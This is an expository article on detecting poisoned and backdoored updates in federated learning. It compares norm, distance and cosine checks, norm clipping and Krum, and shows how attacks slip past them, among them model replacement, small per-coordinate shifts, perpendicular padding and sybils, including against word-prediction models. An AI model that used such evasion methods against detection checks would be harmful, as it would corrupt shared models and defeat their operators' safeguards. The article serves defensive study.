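# Cosine similarity and L2 norm as signals for detecting malicious model updates, and where each fails

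## How federated learning works and why the server inspects updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, without any of them handing over their data. Each party, called a client, uses its own data to compute an update to the model and sends only that update to a central server, which combines the updates from many clients into one. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They intended it for mobile phones, where the photos people take and the words they type are good training data but private. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, list Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit rating for small firms at the Chinese bank WeBank among its uses.

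Because the server never receives the clients' data, it cannot directly tell an honest update from a harmful one, and some clients may be hostile. It does receive each update as a vector, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction. Many proposed defences therefore measure each update's length, direction and distance from the others. These checks take little computation and stop crude attacks, but an attacker who expects them can often craft updates that pass them.

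### One training round

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its output. One of the small digit-recognition networks in the experiments of McMahan and colleagues had about 1.7 million of them. Training adjusts them over many rounds, and Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, describe a typical round in five steps:

1. The server selects some of the available clients. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
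2. The selected clients download the current parameters.
3. Each client trains the model on its own data, which shifts the parameters towards values that fit that data. The difference between the parameters it ends with and the ones it received is its model update.
4. The server collects the updates and combines them, a step called aggregation.
5. The server applies the result to the shared model, and the next round starts from there.

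Avent and colleagues call federated learning on phones the cross-device setting. They report that each round uses 50 to 5,000 devices from a population of one million to ten billion, and that the model takes 500 to 10,000 rounds to converge. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks. There are typically between 2 and 100 of them, and most take part in every round.

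The standard rule for step 4 is federated averaging, a weighted mean in which a client counts in proportion to the number of training examples it holds. With m selected clients, the new model w′ is

w′ = w + (n₁/n)Δ₁ + (n₂/n)Δ₂ + … + (nₘ/n)Δₘ

where w is the current model, Δ₁ is the first client's update, n₁ is the number of examples that client holds, and n is the total over all the selected clients.

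For example, suppose three clients train a model with two parameters. A and B hold 100 examples each and C holds 200, so their updates are weighted 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. A sends the update (0.4, 0.2), B sends (0.2, 0.4) and C sends (0.3, 0.1). The first parameter changes by 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.30, and the same calculation gives 0.20 for the second. The server adds (0.30, 0.20) to the shared model.

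The three updates differ partly because the clients' data differ, so an unusual update does not prove bad intent. The text on one person's phone is not a representative sample of what everybody types. Researchers call client datasets that differ in distribution non-IID (IID stands for "independent and identically distributed").

### What reaches the server

The server cannot check an update by rerunning the client's training, because that would require the client's data. Bagdasaryan and Veit (2018) write in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that the aggregator "by design has no visibility into how these updates are generated". A server with its own test data could evaluate each client's model on it. Without such data, existing server-side defences against backdoors can use only vector metrics and outlier detection, according to *CrowdGuard* (2022), which presents a defence in which clients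 vote on one another's models.

Model updates can still reveal private data. McMahan and colleagues point out that if a model takes as its input the set of words in a text, the non-zero entries of an update can reveal which words the user typed. For this reason some systems use secure aggregation, an interactive protocol that lets the server learn the combined update without learning any client's individual contribution. The design of *BaFFLe* (2020) includes it as an option. Under secure aggregation, the server cannot directly measure each client's update. Checks on length and direction normally assume that the server can read individual updates, and *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption for its own cosine-based defence. The assumption is often reasonable, since *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated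 Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the industrial platforms it surveyed do not use secure aggregation.

### Why plain averaging fails against one hostile client

Suppose B is hostile and wants to move the model by (−3, −2), ten times as far as it would have gone and in the opposite direction. A and C together contribute (0.25, 0.10) to the weighted sum, so B has to contribute (−3.25, −2.10). Because B's weight is a quarter, it sends four times that, (−13, −8.4), and the average is exactly (−3, −2).

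Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server forms any linear combination of the updates with non-zero weights, one client can make the result equal any vector it likes. (In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" participant is one that may behave arbitrarily.) Adding honest clients does not prevent this, since the attacker can compensate by sending a longer vector. The attacker needs to know the other clients' updates and weights to hit an exact target, but it can do damage without that knowledge. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) note in *Fake or Compromised?* that a single client can destroy the shared model by sending very large updates.

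Plain averaging is still the norm. All 14 platforms in the survey by Chen and colleagues offer it, and only three list any defence against poisoning.

### What attackers want, and what they tamper with

Untargeted poisoning aims to lower the shared model's overall accuracy. The loss can be small. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that would have reached 85% accuracy but ends up between 78% and 82%. Because the operator never saw the model reach 85%, they may assume the lower accuracy is the best it can achieve.

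A backdoor changes the model's answer only on inputs that the attacker chooses and preserves its general accuracy, so measuring that accuracy will not expose the attack. In an example from Avent and colleagues, an image classifier labels green cars as birds. The trigger can be a small mark that the attacker adds to the picture, or it can be the car's green color, which requires no change to the picture. Researchers report the attack success rate, the share of the chosen inputs on which the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Backdoors can overlap with attacks meant to degrade the whole model. For example, an attack that spoils the model for everyone except a small group of clients has features of both.

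Attackers also differ in what they tamper with. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts a client's training examples, for instance by swapping labels, and lets the normal training program compute the update. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly. Avent and colleagues observe that data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, since any update that corrupted data produces could also be written directly.

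Corrupted training data cannot produce every update that a client could write directly. Shejwalkar and colleagues explain why. Training follows gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each number. If a component outputs the larger of two numbers, its gradient with respect to either one is always 0 or 1. No training data can make that gradient 7, but a client that writes its own update can put 7 there. Bagdasaryan and Veit found that direct manipulation greatly outperformed data poisoning at planting backdoors. It is also harder, because the attacker has to take control of the software on the device. Many backdoor attacks combine the two methods. In these attacks, which Zhang and colleagues class as hybrid, the attacker trains on corrupted data and then adjusts the training or the resulting update so that it passes inspection.

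### How many clients are hostile, and what they know

Work on defences usually assumes that hostile clients are a minority and may cooperate. Lesaignoux and colleagues allow up to half. Blanchard and colleagues prove their guarantee for Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours, provided 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of hostile clients and n is the total. With 100 clients, at most 48 can be hostile.

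Shejwalkar and colleagues found that earlier studies of untargeted poisoning commonly assumed 20% to 50% of clients were hostile, but they put the plausible ceiling at 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. For an app like Gboard, with about a billion installations, an attacker would have to control 250 million devices to reach 25%. Mozaffari and colleagues think the plausible share depends on how the attacker gets in. An attacker who takes over real devices controls less than 1% of clients, but one who creates fake accounts can make up more than 10% if the application fails to keep them out.

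Random selection further reduces the number of attackers in each round. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a system picks 10 of 100 clients each round, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four of the ten places.

Shejwalkar and colleagues found plain averaging "highly robust" when a low percentage of clients is malicious, but their results are more mixed than that phrase suggests. With 0.01% of clients poisoning the model directly, accuracy on the image benchmark CIFAR10 fell from 86.6% to 82.9%. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, it fell from 83.4% to 73.4%, a loss most operators would take seriously.

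Still, this is far from the total control that Blanchard's result describes. The two findings are compatible because the proof concerns a round in which a hostile client takes part. If 0.01% of clients are hostile and the server picks 50 per round, a hostile client takes part about once in 200 rounds. If ten hospitals all join every round and one is hostile, it takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider a hostile participant unlikely, though, where contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain the software.

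A client that takes part in a round receives the current model, so most studies assume that the attacker can read it. They usually assume that the attacker also knows the training procedure, and often the server's aggregation rule. Studies disagree about whether the attacker knows the honest clients' updates. Blanchard and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that the attacker knows them all. Chen and colleagues reject this as impractical because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client before computing anything, and might then miss the submission deadline.

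I suspect less hangs on this dispute than it seems to, because an attacker can estimate what it cannot observe.

In the attack described by Shejwalkar and colleagues, the compromised clients first train honestly on their own data, and the attacker uses the average of their updates to estimate the average of the honest clients' updates. The estimate is less accurate when the attacker controls few clients or when their data are unrepresentative, but it takes little extra work and breaks none of the system's rules.

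### What the server measures, and what it can do about it

The L2 norm of an update is its length, which measures the size of the change the client proposes. The L2 distance between two updates is the length of their difference, which grows when they differ in size, direction or both. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two updates. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. To use distance or cosine similarity, the server needs a reference vector, which may be the mean of the round's updates, the previous round's aggregate, or an update that the server computes itself from a small amount of trusted data.

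B's malicious update fails on every count. It is about 35 times as long as A's, it lies far from both honest updates, and it points almost directly away from them. The server then has three possible responses. Filtering leaves the update out. Down-weighting keeps it but gives it a smaller share in the average; filtering, as Wang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, remark, amounts to a weight of zero. Norm clipping shrinks the update to a maximum length and leaves its direction as it was. The responses lead to quite different results in the example:

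| Server's response to B | Change to the shared model |
|---|---|
| None | (−3.00, −2.00) |
| Down-weighting B to a tenth of its normal weight | (−0.10, −0.14) |
| Clipping B to a length of 0.5 | (0.15, 0.03) |
| Filtering B out | (0.33, 0.13) |
| *For comparison: B is honest* | *(0.30, 0.20)* |

Down-weighting alone still moves the model backwards, because a vector 35 times too long outweighs an honest client's update even at a tenth of the weight. Clipping restores forward movement without requiring the server to decide whether B is hostile, but B's update still reduces that movement. Filtering comes closest to the honest outcome here, but it also does the most harm if B turns out to be an honest client with unusual data, because the model then learns nothing from B.

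These defenses work only if B's update stands out. If B had sent an update with about the same length and direction as A's, the server would have had no reason to filter it or reduce its weight, and clipping would have left it unchanged.

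## What length, distance and angle measure

Whether a malicious update stands out depends on which quantity the server computes. *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* (Wang, Hu and Zou, 2023) lists 24 defences that judge clients by L2 norm, L2 distance or cosine similarity. Seventeen use cosine similarity, seven use distance and six use the norm, with six of the 24 using two of these measures. The measures give overlapping information, so adding a second one can help less than a designer might expect.

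### Definitions and the identity that links them

Let u be an update with entries u₁, u₂, …, uₖ, one for each of the model's k parameters, and let v be another. By Pythagoras' theorem, the L2 norm of u is

‖u‖ = √(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₖ²)

The L2 distance between u and v is ‖u − v‖, the same formula applied to u − v. Cosine similarity uses the dot product u·v, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₖvₖ. Dividing it by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the updates:

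cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

In the three-client example of the previous section, A sent (0.4, 0.2) and B, when honest, sent (0.2, 0.4). Both updates have a norm of about 0.45, and the distance between them is 0.28. Their dot product is 0.16, so their cosine similarity is 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees.

A short calculation ties the three quantities together. Each squared difference expands as (u₁ − v₁)² = u₁² + v₁² − 2u₁v₁. Adding up these expansions for all k parameters gives

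‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2‖u‖ ‖v‖ cos(u, v)

This is the law of cosines, which holds in any number of dimensions. For A and B, it gives a squared distance of 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.32 = 0.08, so the distance is about 0.28. A server can therefore compute the distance from the two norms and the cosine.

If updates u and v both have length 1, the squared distance between them is 2(1 − cos(u, v)). The distance is then 0 for updates in the same direction, 1.41 for perpendicular ones and 2 for opposite ones. Once a server has rescaled all updates to the same length, distance and cosine rank them in the same order, so computing both is redundant.

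Norm and cosine can vary independently. Multiplying an update u by 10 multiplies both its norm and its dot product with another vector by 10, so the cosine between them stays the same. This holds for any positive factor, so a limit on cosine cannot separate a small step from an enormous one. A negative factor flips the cosine's sign, but u and −u have the same norm, so a limit on norm cannot separate a step forwards from a step backwards. *FLTrust* (2020) presents a defence that uses both measures, because an attacker can change an update's direction or increase its length.

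### Parallel and perpendicular parts

To see what each quantity responds to, split the update in two relative to the reference vector r. The parallel part lies along r. Its signed length is p = ‖u‖ cos(u, r), which is negative if the update points backwards. The perpendicular part is whatever remains, at right angles to r, and q is its length. Then

- norm = √(p² + q²)
- cosine similarity to r = p / √(p² + q²)
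- distance to r = √((p − ‖r‖)² + q²)

For a given reference, length, distance and angle depend only on p and q, not on the direction of the perpendicular part. In a model with k parameters, there are k − 1 independent directions perpendicular to the reference. An update can therefore match honest ones on all three measures and still move the model in a different direction.

Suppose the reference has length 1, and an honest client's update is the reference plus a perpendicular part of length 3. The table compares this update with three altered versions.

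| Update | Parallel part | Length of perpendicular part | Norm | Cosine | Distance to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 3 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 3.00 |
| Scaled tenfold | 10 | 30 | 31.6 | 0.32 | 31.3 |
| Reversed | −1 | 3 | 3.16 | −0.32 | 3.61 |
| Reversed and shrunk to a tenth | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.32 | −0.32 | 1.14 |

Scaling clearly changes the norm and the distance. Reversal flips the sign of the cosine and leaves the norm unchanged, but it raises the distance only from 3.00 to 3.61, because the perpendicular part contributes 9 to the squared distance in both cases and the reversal adds just 4. If the perpendicular part had been 0.1 long, reversing the update would have raised the distance from 0.1 to 2.0. Distance is therefore a good test for reversal when honest updates lie close to the reference, but not when they are mostly perpendicular to it.

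A second weakness is that a small distance may only mean that the client sent very little. In the last row, the shrunken, reversed update is much closer to the reference than the honest update is. An update of all zeros, at a distance of 1, is also closer than the honest one.

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) presents FoolsGold, a defence against sybils, which are fake clients under one attacker's control. It gives two reasons for using cosine rather than distance. The first, which is sound, is that the lengths of honest updates depend on settings the server does not control, such as each client's learning rate (the size of its training steps). The second is that sybils can vary the lengths of their updates to look different from one another, whereas changing direction would weaken the attack. The claim about direction is too strong, because adding a part perpendicular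 to the attacker's goal changes an update's direction without reducing its component towards that goal.

### Why honest updates can be nearly perpendicular

Cosines much lower than 0.32 are ordinary for honest clients in a large model. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular, and the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains why. If the first axis is chosen to point along one vector, that vector's cosine with a random vector of length 1 is the random vector's first entry. The squares of the random vector's k entries add up to 1, and every direction is equally likely, so each square averages 1/k and the typical size of the cosine is 1/√k.

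The typical size of the cosine between two random directions is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.0008 in the 1.7-million-parameter digit-recognition network of McMahan and colleagues. For a network of that size, the textbook's bound implies that the chance of a cosine above 0.005 or below −0.005 is less than one in a million.

*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) derives the same 1/√k for vectors whose entries are independent and average zero. A formula in *Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (2024), for entries drawn uniformly from a fixed range, shows why the zero average matters. If the range is symmetric about zero, the cosine tends to 0 as the dimension grows, but if it runs from 0 to 1, the cosine tends to 0.75 because all the vectors share an offset. Honest updates share something like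 this offset to the extent that the clients' data push the model in the same direction.

*On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) measured the cosine similarity between clients' updates, with no attacker present, on two image recognition tasks and two text prediction tasks. Each round had 50 clients, and the cosine was averaged over all 1,225 pairs. Under federated averaging, where each client sends the result of several training steps, the average fell close to zero within a few rounds on every task. It stayed noticeably higher when clients sent a single gradient instead, probably because several steps take each client further towards its own data.

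Bagdasaryan and colleagues also found honest updates "almost orthogonal". The variance of their cosines was 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, a standard deviation of 0.0006, which is about what chance alone would give in a model with 2.7 million parameters, the size of their image classifier. But in *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026), honest clients' updates were moderately similar to each other until random noise, which some systems add to protect privacy, brought their cosines close to zero.

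A model can learn from updates that look almost unrelated in pairs. If m updates all have length L and every pair has cosine c, the squared length of their plain average is

L² (c + (1 − c)/m)

Averaging preserves the part that the updates have in common (the first term) and shrinks the rest. With c = 0.01, the common part accounts for about a third of the average's squared length with 50 clients and about nine tenths with 1,000. If c is zero, the length of the average is L/√m, so it halves each time the number of clients quadruples. *On Large-Cohort Training* reports this square-root pattern in its experiments. The pattern matters for a server that uses the average to set a length limit, because with 50 perpendicular updates, each honest client's update is about seven times as long as the average.

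Even a cosine of 0.01 may not be negligible as evidence. In a network of 1.7 million parameters, it is 13 times the typical value produced by chance. This comparison somewhat overstates the evidence, because real updates do not vary all their parameters freely, and chance can produce larger cosines when fewer parameters vary. In the word-prediction model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, for example, 94% of the parameters represent individual words, and a client changes only those for words that occur in its own text.

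When updates are mutually perpendicular and all have length 1, every pair is also the same distance apart, 1.41. If one client reverses its update, its distance from each of the others stays at 1.41 and its cosine with each stays at zero, so comparing pairs of clients does not reveal the change. If it instead scales its update tenfold, its distance from every other client rises to about 10.

This last case bears on a claim by Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*, that L2 distance "becomes meaningless" in high dimensions. They rely on a theorem that, under certain conditions, relative contrast tends to zero as the dimension grows. Relative contrast is the difference between the farthest and nearest distances, divided by the nearest. But the theorem concerns points drawn from a common distribution. If honest distances are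 all alike, an update that is ten times too long becomes easier to spot. A difference in direction is hard to detect from those distances, and cosine similarity doesn't necessarily solve this, because it also concentrates in high dimensions.

Huang and colleagues add Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between entries, because the gap between the largest and smallest distances grows faster than it does for L2 distance, by a factor of √k, where k is the number of entries. However, when entries are independent, Manhattan distances are also larger by a factor of about √k, so the gap relative to the distances shrinks at the same rate for both. Manhattan distance may still help in practice, but this argument does not establish that it will.

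### Comparing updates and comparing whole models

In some systems, clients return their whole trained model, so the server can compare models directly instead of comparing updates. Wang, Hu and Zou define norm, distance and cosine on models. Using models instead of updates greatly changes the norm and cosine.

Suppose the shared model's weights form a vector w with an L2 norm of 100. One client's update is u, which has a norm of 1 and is perpendicular to w, and another client's update is −u. The cosine between the updates is −1. The clients' models, w + u and w − u, have a dot product of 100² − 1² = 9,999, and each has a squared norm of 10,001, so the cosine between the models is 0.9998. It is this high because both models consist almost entirely of the weights the server sent out.

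The shared weights also obscure the size of an update when the server computes the norm of a whole model. Scaling u tenfold raises the norm of the client's model only from 100.005 to 100.5. The shared weights don't affect the distance between models, because they cancel: (w + u) − (w − u) = 2u. A server that receives whole models should therefore subtract the model it sent out before computing a norm or a cosine.

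Comparing a client's model with the shared model has a legitimate use, but it measures something else. When u is perpendicular to w, their cosine is

cos(w, w + u) = ‖w‖ / √(‖w‖² + ‖u‖²)

which depends on the update's length and not on its direction. An update of length 1 gives 0.99995, one of length 10 gives 0.995, and reversing either changes nothing. *Addressing the Collaboration Dilemma in Low-Data Federated Learning via Transient Sparsity* (2025) uses a cosine of this kind to track how much each layer of the shared model has changed since an earlier round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that it responds when an attacker scales an update, which the cosine between two updates does not.

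The defence by Huang and colleagues mixes the two conventions. It measures distance on updates but computes the cosine between each client's whole model and the shared one, then treats the result as the update's angle. When an update is nearly perpendicular to the weights, this cosine mostly reflects the update's length, which the distance already measures. The defence later rescales the scores by their spread across clients, so tiny differences in cosine can still affect the result, but they still mainly reflect differences in length.

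A server can also apply any of these formulas to one part of the network. In *Secure Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering*, Yaldiz, Zhang and Avestimehr (2023) had ten clients train separately on non-IID handwritten digits and compared their models layer by layer. The last layer differed most between clients, mainly because the clients held different mixes of digits. Checks on that layer are therefore more sensitive both to poisoned labels and to honest clients with an unusual mix.

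### The choice of reference vector

Cosine and distance are only as informative as the reference vector an update is compared with. The mean of the round's updates is the easiest reference to obtain, but using it assumes that honest clients determine its direction. In the previous section, B's hostile update moved the weighted average to (−3, −2). B's cosine with that average is 1.00, while A's is −0.99 and C's is −0.96. A server that filtered out updates with negative cosines would discard those of both honest clients and keep the attacker's.

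The mean also includes the update being inspected. If ten updates are mutually perpendicular and each has length 3.16, their mean has length 1, and each update is the sum of that mean and a part perpendicular to it of length 3, as in the table above. Each update has a cosine of 0.32 with the mean only because the mean includes that update, and its cosine with the mean of the other nine would be zero.

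*Secure-CHG* (2026) argues that late in training the mean update shrinks towards random noise, so about half of all honest updates have a negative cosine with it. That estimate applies when the mean excludes the client being checked. If the mean includes that client, the client's own update usually keeps the cosine slightly positive in a large model. This also happens for a hostile client, so the cosine still fails to separate hostile clients from honest ones.

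Using the previous round's aggregate as the reference prevents this round's attackers from moving it, but this assumes that the earlier round was clean and that the model is still moving in the same direction. *KeTS* (2025) instead compares each client's update with that client's previous one, by both cosine and distance. This avoids penalising a client merely because its data differ from other clients' data, but the client has to take part regularly and to have behaved honestly at first. Hospitals that join every round can meet the first condition, but a phone that the server picks from millions will rarely have a recent update to compare. A client that is hostile from its first round can also send malicious updates that are consistent with its earlier ones.

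The server can also compute a reference itself. In *FLTrust*, it trains on its own small dataset, perhaps 100 examples, and uses the direction and length of the resulting update for comparison. Google, for instance, has collected such data by having employees type with Gboard. Hostile clients cannot alter the server's update within a round. However, the server's data must be clean and must not differ too much from the clients' data overall. *FLTrust* cautions against including the server's update in the average with the clients' updates, because such a small dataset may not be representative.

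Comparing clients with one another requires no central reference, but the server must decide whether similarity suggests honest or malicious behaviour. Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours, assumes that honest updates cluster together. FoolsGold instead assumes that sybils' updates are more alike than honest clients' updates, because sybils share a goal while honest clients have distinct data. It adds up each client's updates over many rounds before comparing them, so that random variation between rounds cancels out and the common goal is easier to detect. *STAR-FL* (2026) sorts the clients' last-layer updates into two clusters and similarly assumes that the malicious cluster has the higher average cosine similarity.

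This approach fails if the attacker has only one client, since there is no other malicious client for it to resemble. *Mitigating Sybils* reports its worst results in that case. In one such test, on network-intrusion data, FoolsGold also penalised an honest client for supposedly colluding with the attacker.

Yaldiz and colleagues compare each client's last-layer update with the shared model's last-layer weights and treat a high cosine as a warning sign. The defence assumes that honest updates become nearly perpendicular to the weights as training converges, while hostile ones do not. In a test with 100 clients, 30% of the participants turned hostile at round 200, and the average cosine rose sharply. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute the low honest cosines to updates getting smaller near convergence, but shrinking an update does not change its cosine. For the cosine to fall, honest updates must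 also change direction relative to the weights, and experiments are needed to check whether they do so on other tasks.

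## Defences that use length or distance, and what they miss

Averaging dilutes each client's update. Bagdasaryan and Veit found that when an attacker trains a backdoored model and submits the update in the normal way, averaging cancels most of the backdoor and later rounds soon erase the rest. They therefore devised model replacement, in which the attacker scales up the update until the backdoor survives averaging. This makes the update noticeably long, so a limit on length is an obvious defence.

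### Model replacement

Let w be the current shared model and x the backdoored model that the attacker wants to put in its place. A client whose training led from w to x would normally send x − w. If the server gives this client a weight of a in the average, the attacker sends (x − w)/a instead, and the new model is

w′ = w + a · (x − w)/a + h = x + h

where h is the weighted sum of the honest updates. Late in training the honest updates mostly cancel, so h is small and the shared model ends up close to x. The attacker does not need to know the honest updates for this to work.

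In both tasks that Bagdasaryan and Veit tested, a was 1/100, so the attacker scaled its update by 100. One hostile client in one round raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without lowering ordinary accuracy. The backdoor then faded, though even a weak one in the word-prediction task lasted more than 20 rounds. Data poisoning alone could not plant a backdoor in a single round. When attackers took part repeatedly in the image task, data poisoning needed 20% of the clients to match what model replacement achieved with 1%.

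The scaling makes the update a hundred times as long without changing its cosine similarity to other updates. Smaller scaling factors also gave high success rates on word prediction, so an attacker can give up some reliability for a shorter update.

### Norm clipping

A server that uses norm clipping replaces each update u with

clip(u) = u · min(1, M/‖u‖)

where M is the bound. If M is 3, an update of length 2 stays as it is and one of length 100 shrinks to 3. Whatever a client sends, it can then move the shared model by at most aM in one round. With 30 equally weighted clients and M = 3, that is 0.1. Several hostile clients can add their shares together, so three of them could move the model by 0.3.

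The limit depends on the weight a as well as on M. Under federated averaging, a client that overstates how many examples it holds gains influence even if the server clips its update. The server can prevent this by capping the count or by weighting all clients equally.

Instead of clipping, a server could discard every update longer than M. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) points out that this makes no difference against an attacker who knows M, because that attacker will always stay within it. Discarding also removes long updates from honest clients, which clipping would keep in the average.

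The right value of M depends on the length of honest updates, which varies between tasks and during training. *FTA* (2023), a backdoor attack paper, starts its experiments from an untrained model, where honest lengths fluctuate too much for a fixed bound. The server therefore resets M every round to the average length, excluding the largest and smallest updates. A bound at the average will usually shorten many honest updates too.

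### How well clipping stops backdoors

Sun and colleagues tested clipping on EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 3,383 people. The attacker wanted the model to read 7s by 30 particular writers as 1s. In every round, one of the 30 clients was malicious and kept its update within the clipping bound. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had an L2 norm below 2. A bound of 5 did not stop the backdoor, but a bound of 3 did, with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy.

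They also tried a bound of 5 with a small amount of random noise, which weakened the backdoor further with little loss of accuracy. This combination is called weak differential privacy. Full differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about any one participant and generally requires much more noise.

In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020) repeated the EMNIST test with a different backdoor (a single white pixel in the corner of the image) and added three other tasks. Each round again included one attacker. The table gives the attack success rates.

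| Task | No defence | Clipping (bound) | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (EMNIST) | 88% | 37% (5), 7% (3) | 16% (5) |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 90% | 26% (10) | 14% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 95% | 43% (15) | 35% |
| Word prediction, three trigger sentences | 78–83% | 60–70% (10) | 55–60% |

The bounds are not comparable between tasks, because the length of an honest update depends on the model and the training settings. At every bound in the table, clipping alone left ordinary accuracy roughly unchanged. It gave a good deal of protection on digits but very little on word prediction. A tighter bound might have protected word prediction better, at the risk of slowing honest training.

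When Naseri and colleagues added enough noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee, the attack's success rate on digits fell to 6%, but ordinary accuracy also fell, from above 90% to 78%. Bagdasaryan and Veit had reported a similar trade-off on word prediction, where the bounds and noise levels that stopped their backdoors also greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

### Krum and selection by distance

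Krum, the best-known rule based on distance, compares updates with one another, whereas clipping treats each one in isolation. For each of the n updates, the server adds up the squared L2 distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where f is the number of hostile clients the rule is set to tolerate. It then applies the update with the lowest total and discards the others. Model replacement relies on a very long update, which is far from all the others, so Krum rejects it without a length limit.

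Blanchard and colleagues count only the nearest neighbours because two hostile clients could defeat a rule that counted every distance. One would send an extreme vector to pull the mean far from the honest updates, and the other would submit that mean. The mean has the smallest sum of squared distances to all the vectors, so the server would select it.

Krum's guarantee also requires honest updates to lie close to the true gradient, the gradient computed on everyone's data. With 51 clients, 12 of them hostile, the proof requires an honest update's typical distance from the true gradient to be less than 1/23 of that gradient's length. Any two honest updates within that distance have a cosine similarity above 0.99. In federated learning with large models, the similarity between honest updates is often close to zero, and the proof then does not apply.

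Krum can perform badly on non-IID data even when nobody attacks. On non-IID CIFAR10, Shejwalkar and colleagues report an accuracy of 46.9% for Krum and 86.6% for plain averaging, probably because Krum keeps only one client's update per round. Multi-Krum, a variant that averages several selected updates, reaches 86.2%.

When honest updates are widely spread, closeness to other updates is also a poor sign of honesty. Suppose every honest update has a shared part of length 1 and an individual part of length 3, and the individual parts are at right angles to the shared part and to one another. The squared distance between two honest updates is then 9 + 9 = 18. If an attacker sends the shared part reversed and shrunk to a tenth of its length, its squared distance from each honest update is only 1.1² + 9 = 10.2, so Krum selects it and the model moves slightly backwards. *Fall of Empires* (2019)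 proves that Krum can select a small reversed copy of the honest mean when honest updates are far enough apart. Clipping also leaves such a short update unchanged, but the server then averages it with the honest updates instead of using it alone.

Krum also makes backdoors easier to plant. The server applies the selected update without averaging it with others, so the attacker does not need to scale it up. Bagdasaryan and Veit simulated a round with 1,000 clients in which the honest updates were widely scattered. An attacker controlling a tiny fraction of the clients could submit a backdoored model close to the current one, and Krum would select it with high probability.

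### Small shifts within the honest spread

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small changes to many parameters can be enough for an attack, whereas early work on defences assumed that an attacker has to change at least some parameters by a large amount. In each coordinate, the attacker shifts the mean of the honest values by a small number of standard deviations, z. It can estimate the mean and standard deviation from the clients it controls.

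To see why distance does not expose this, let σ₁, σ₂, …, σₖ be the standard deviations of the honest updates in the k coordinates. An honest update's typical distance from the mean is

s = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₖ²)

The malicious update differs from the mean by zσ₁ in the first coordinate, zσ₂ in the second and so on, so its distance from the mean is zs, where s is the distance of a typical honest update. With z = 0.5, the malicious update is half as far from the mean as a typical honest one, so any upper limit on distance that excludes it also excludes most honest clients.

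Comparing clients with one another also favours the attacker. The squared distance between two honest updates averages 2s², while that between the malicious update and an honest one averages (1 + z²)s². When z is below 1, the second average is smaller, so Krum tends to select the malicious update. If several hostile clients send identical copies, the distance between those copies is zero, which improves their scores further. With 12 hostile clients out of 51, we would expect from these averages that Krum would select a copy up to a z of about 1.36. In the experiment by Baruch and colleagues with those numbers, Krum selected the malicious update at a z of 1.5, so this estimate is slightly low.

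A shift of this size does damage because honest deviations from the mean point in many directions and largely cancel, while the attacker's shift reaches the model in full under Krum. In the example with a shared part of length 1 and individual parts of length 3, a shift with z = 0.5 is about 1.5 long, which exceeds the useful shared part. With 20% of clients hostile and z = 1, Krum lost 66% of its accuracy on CIFAR10 and plain averaging lost 28%.

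An attacker can use the same approach to plant a backdoor, by training towards it while keeping every parameter within z standard deviations of the mean. The next table gives the results for z = 0.2, where 12 of 51 clients are hostile and the trigger is a bright square in the corner of the image. Trimmed mean discards the most extreme values in each coordinate before averaging. Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly and then a trimmed mean.

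| Aggregation rule | Attack success, MNIST digits | Attack success, CIFAR10 | Ordinary accuracy, CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 36.9% | 7.3% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% | 55.6% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% | 52.5% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% | 51.9% |
| *No attack* | – | – | *59.6%* |

Plain averaging did best because the honest majority diluted the shift, but it is not safe. With a larger shift and more emphasis on the backdoor, the attack reached 100% on MNIST under plain averaging as well, and model replacement easily defeats averaging.

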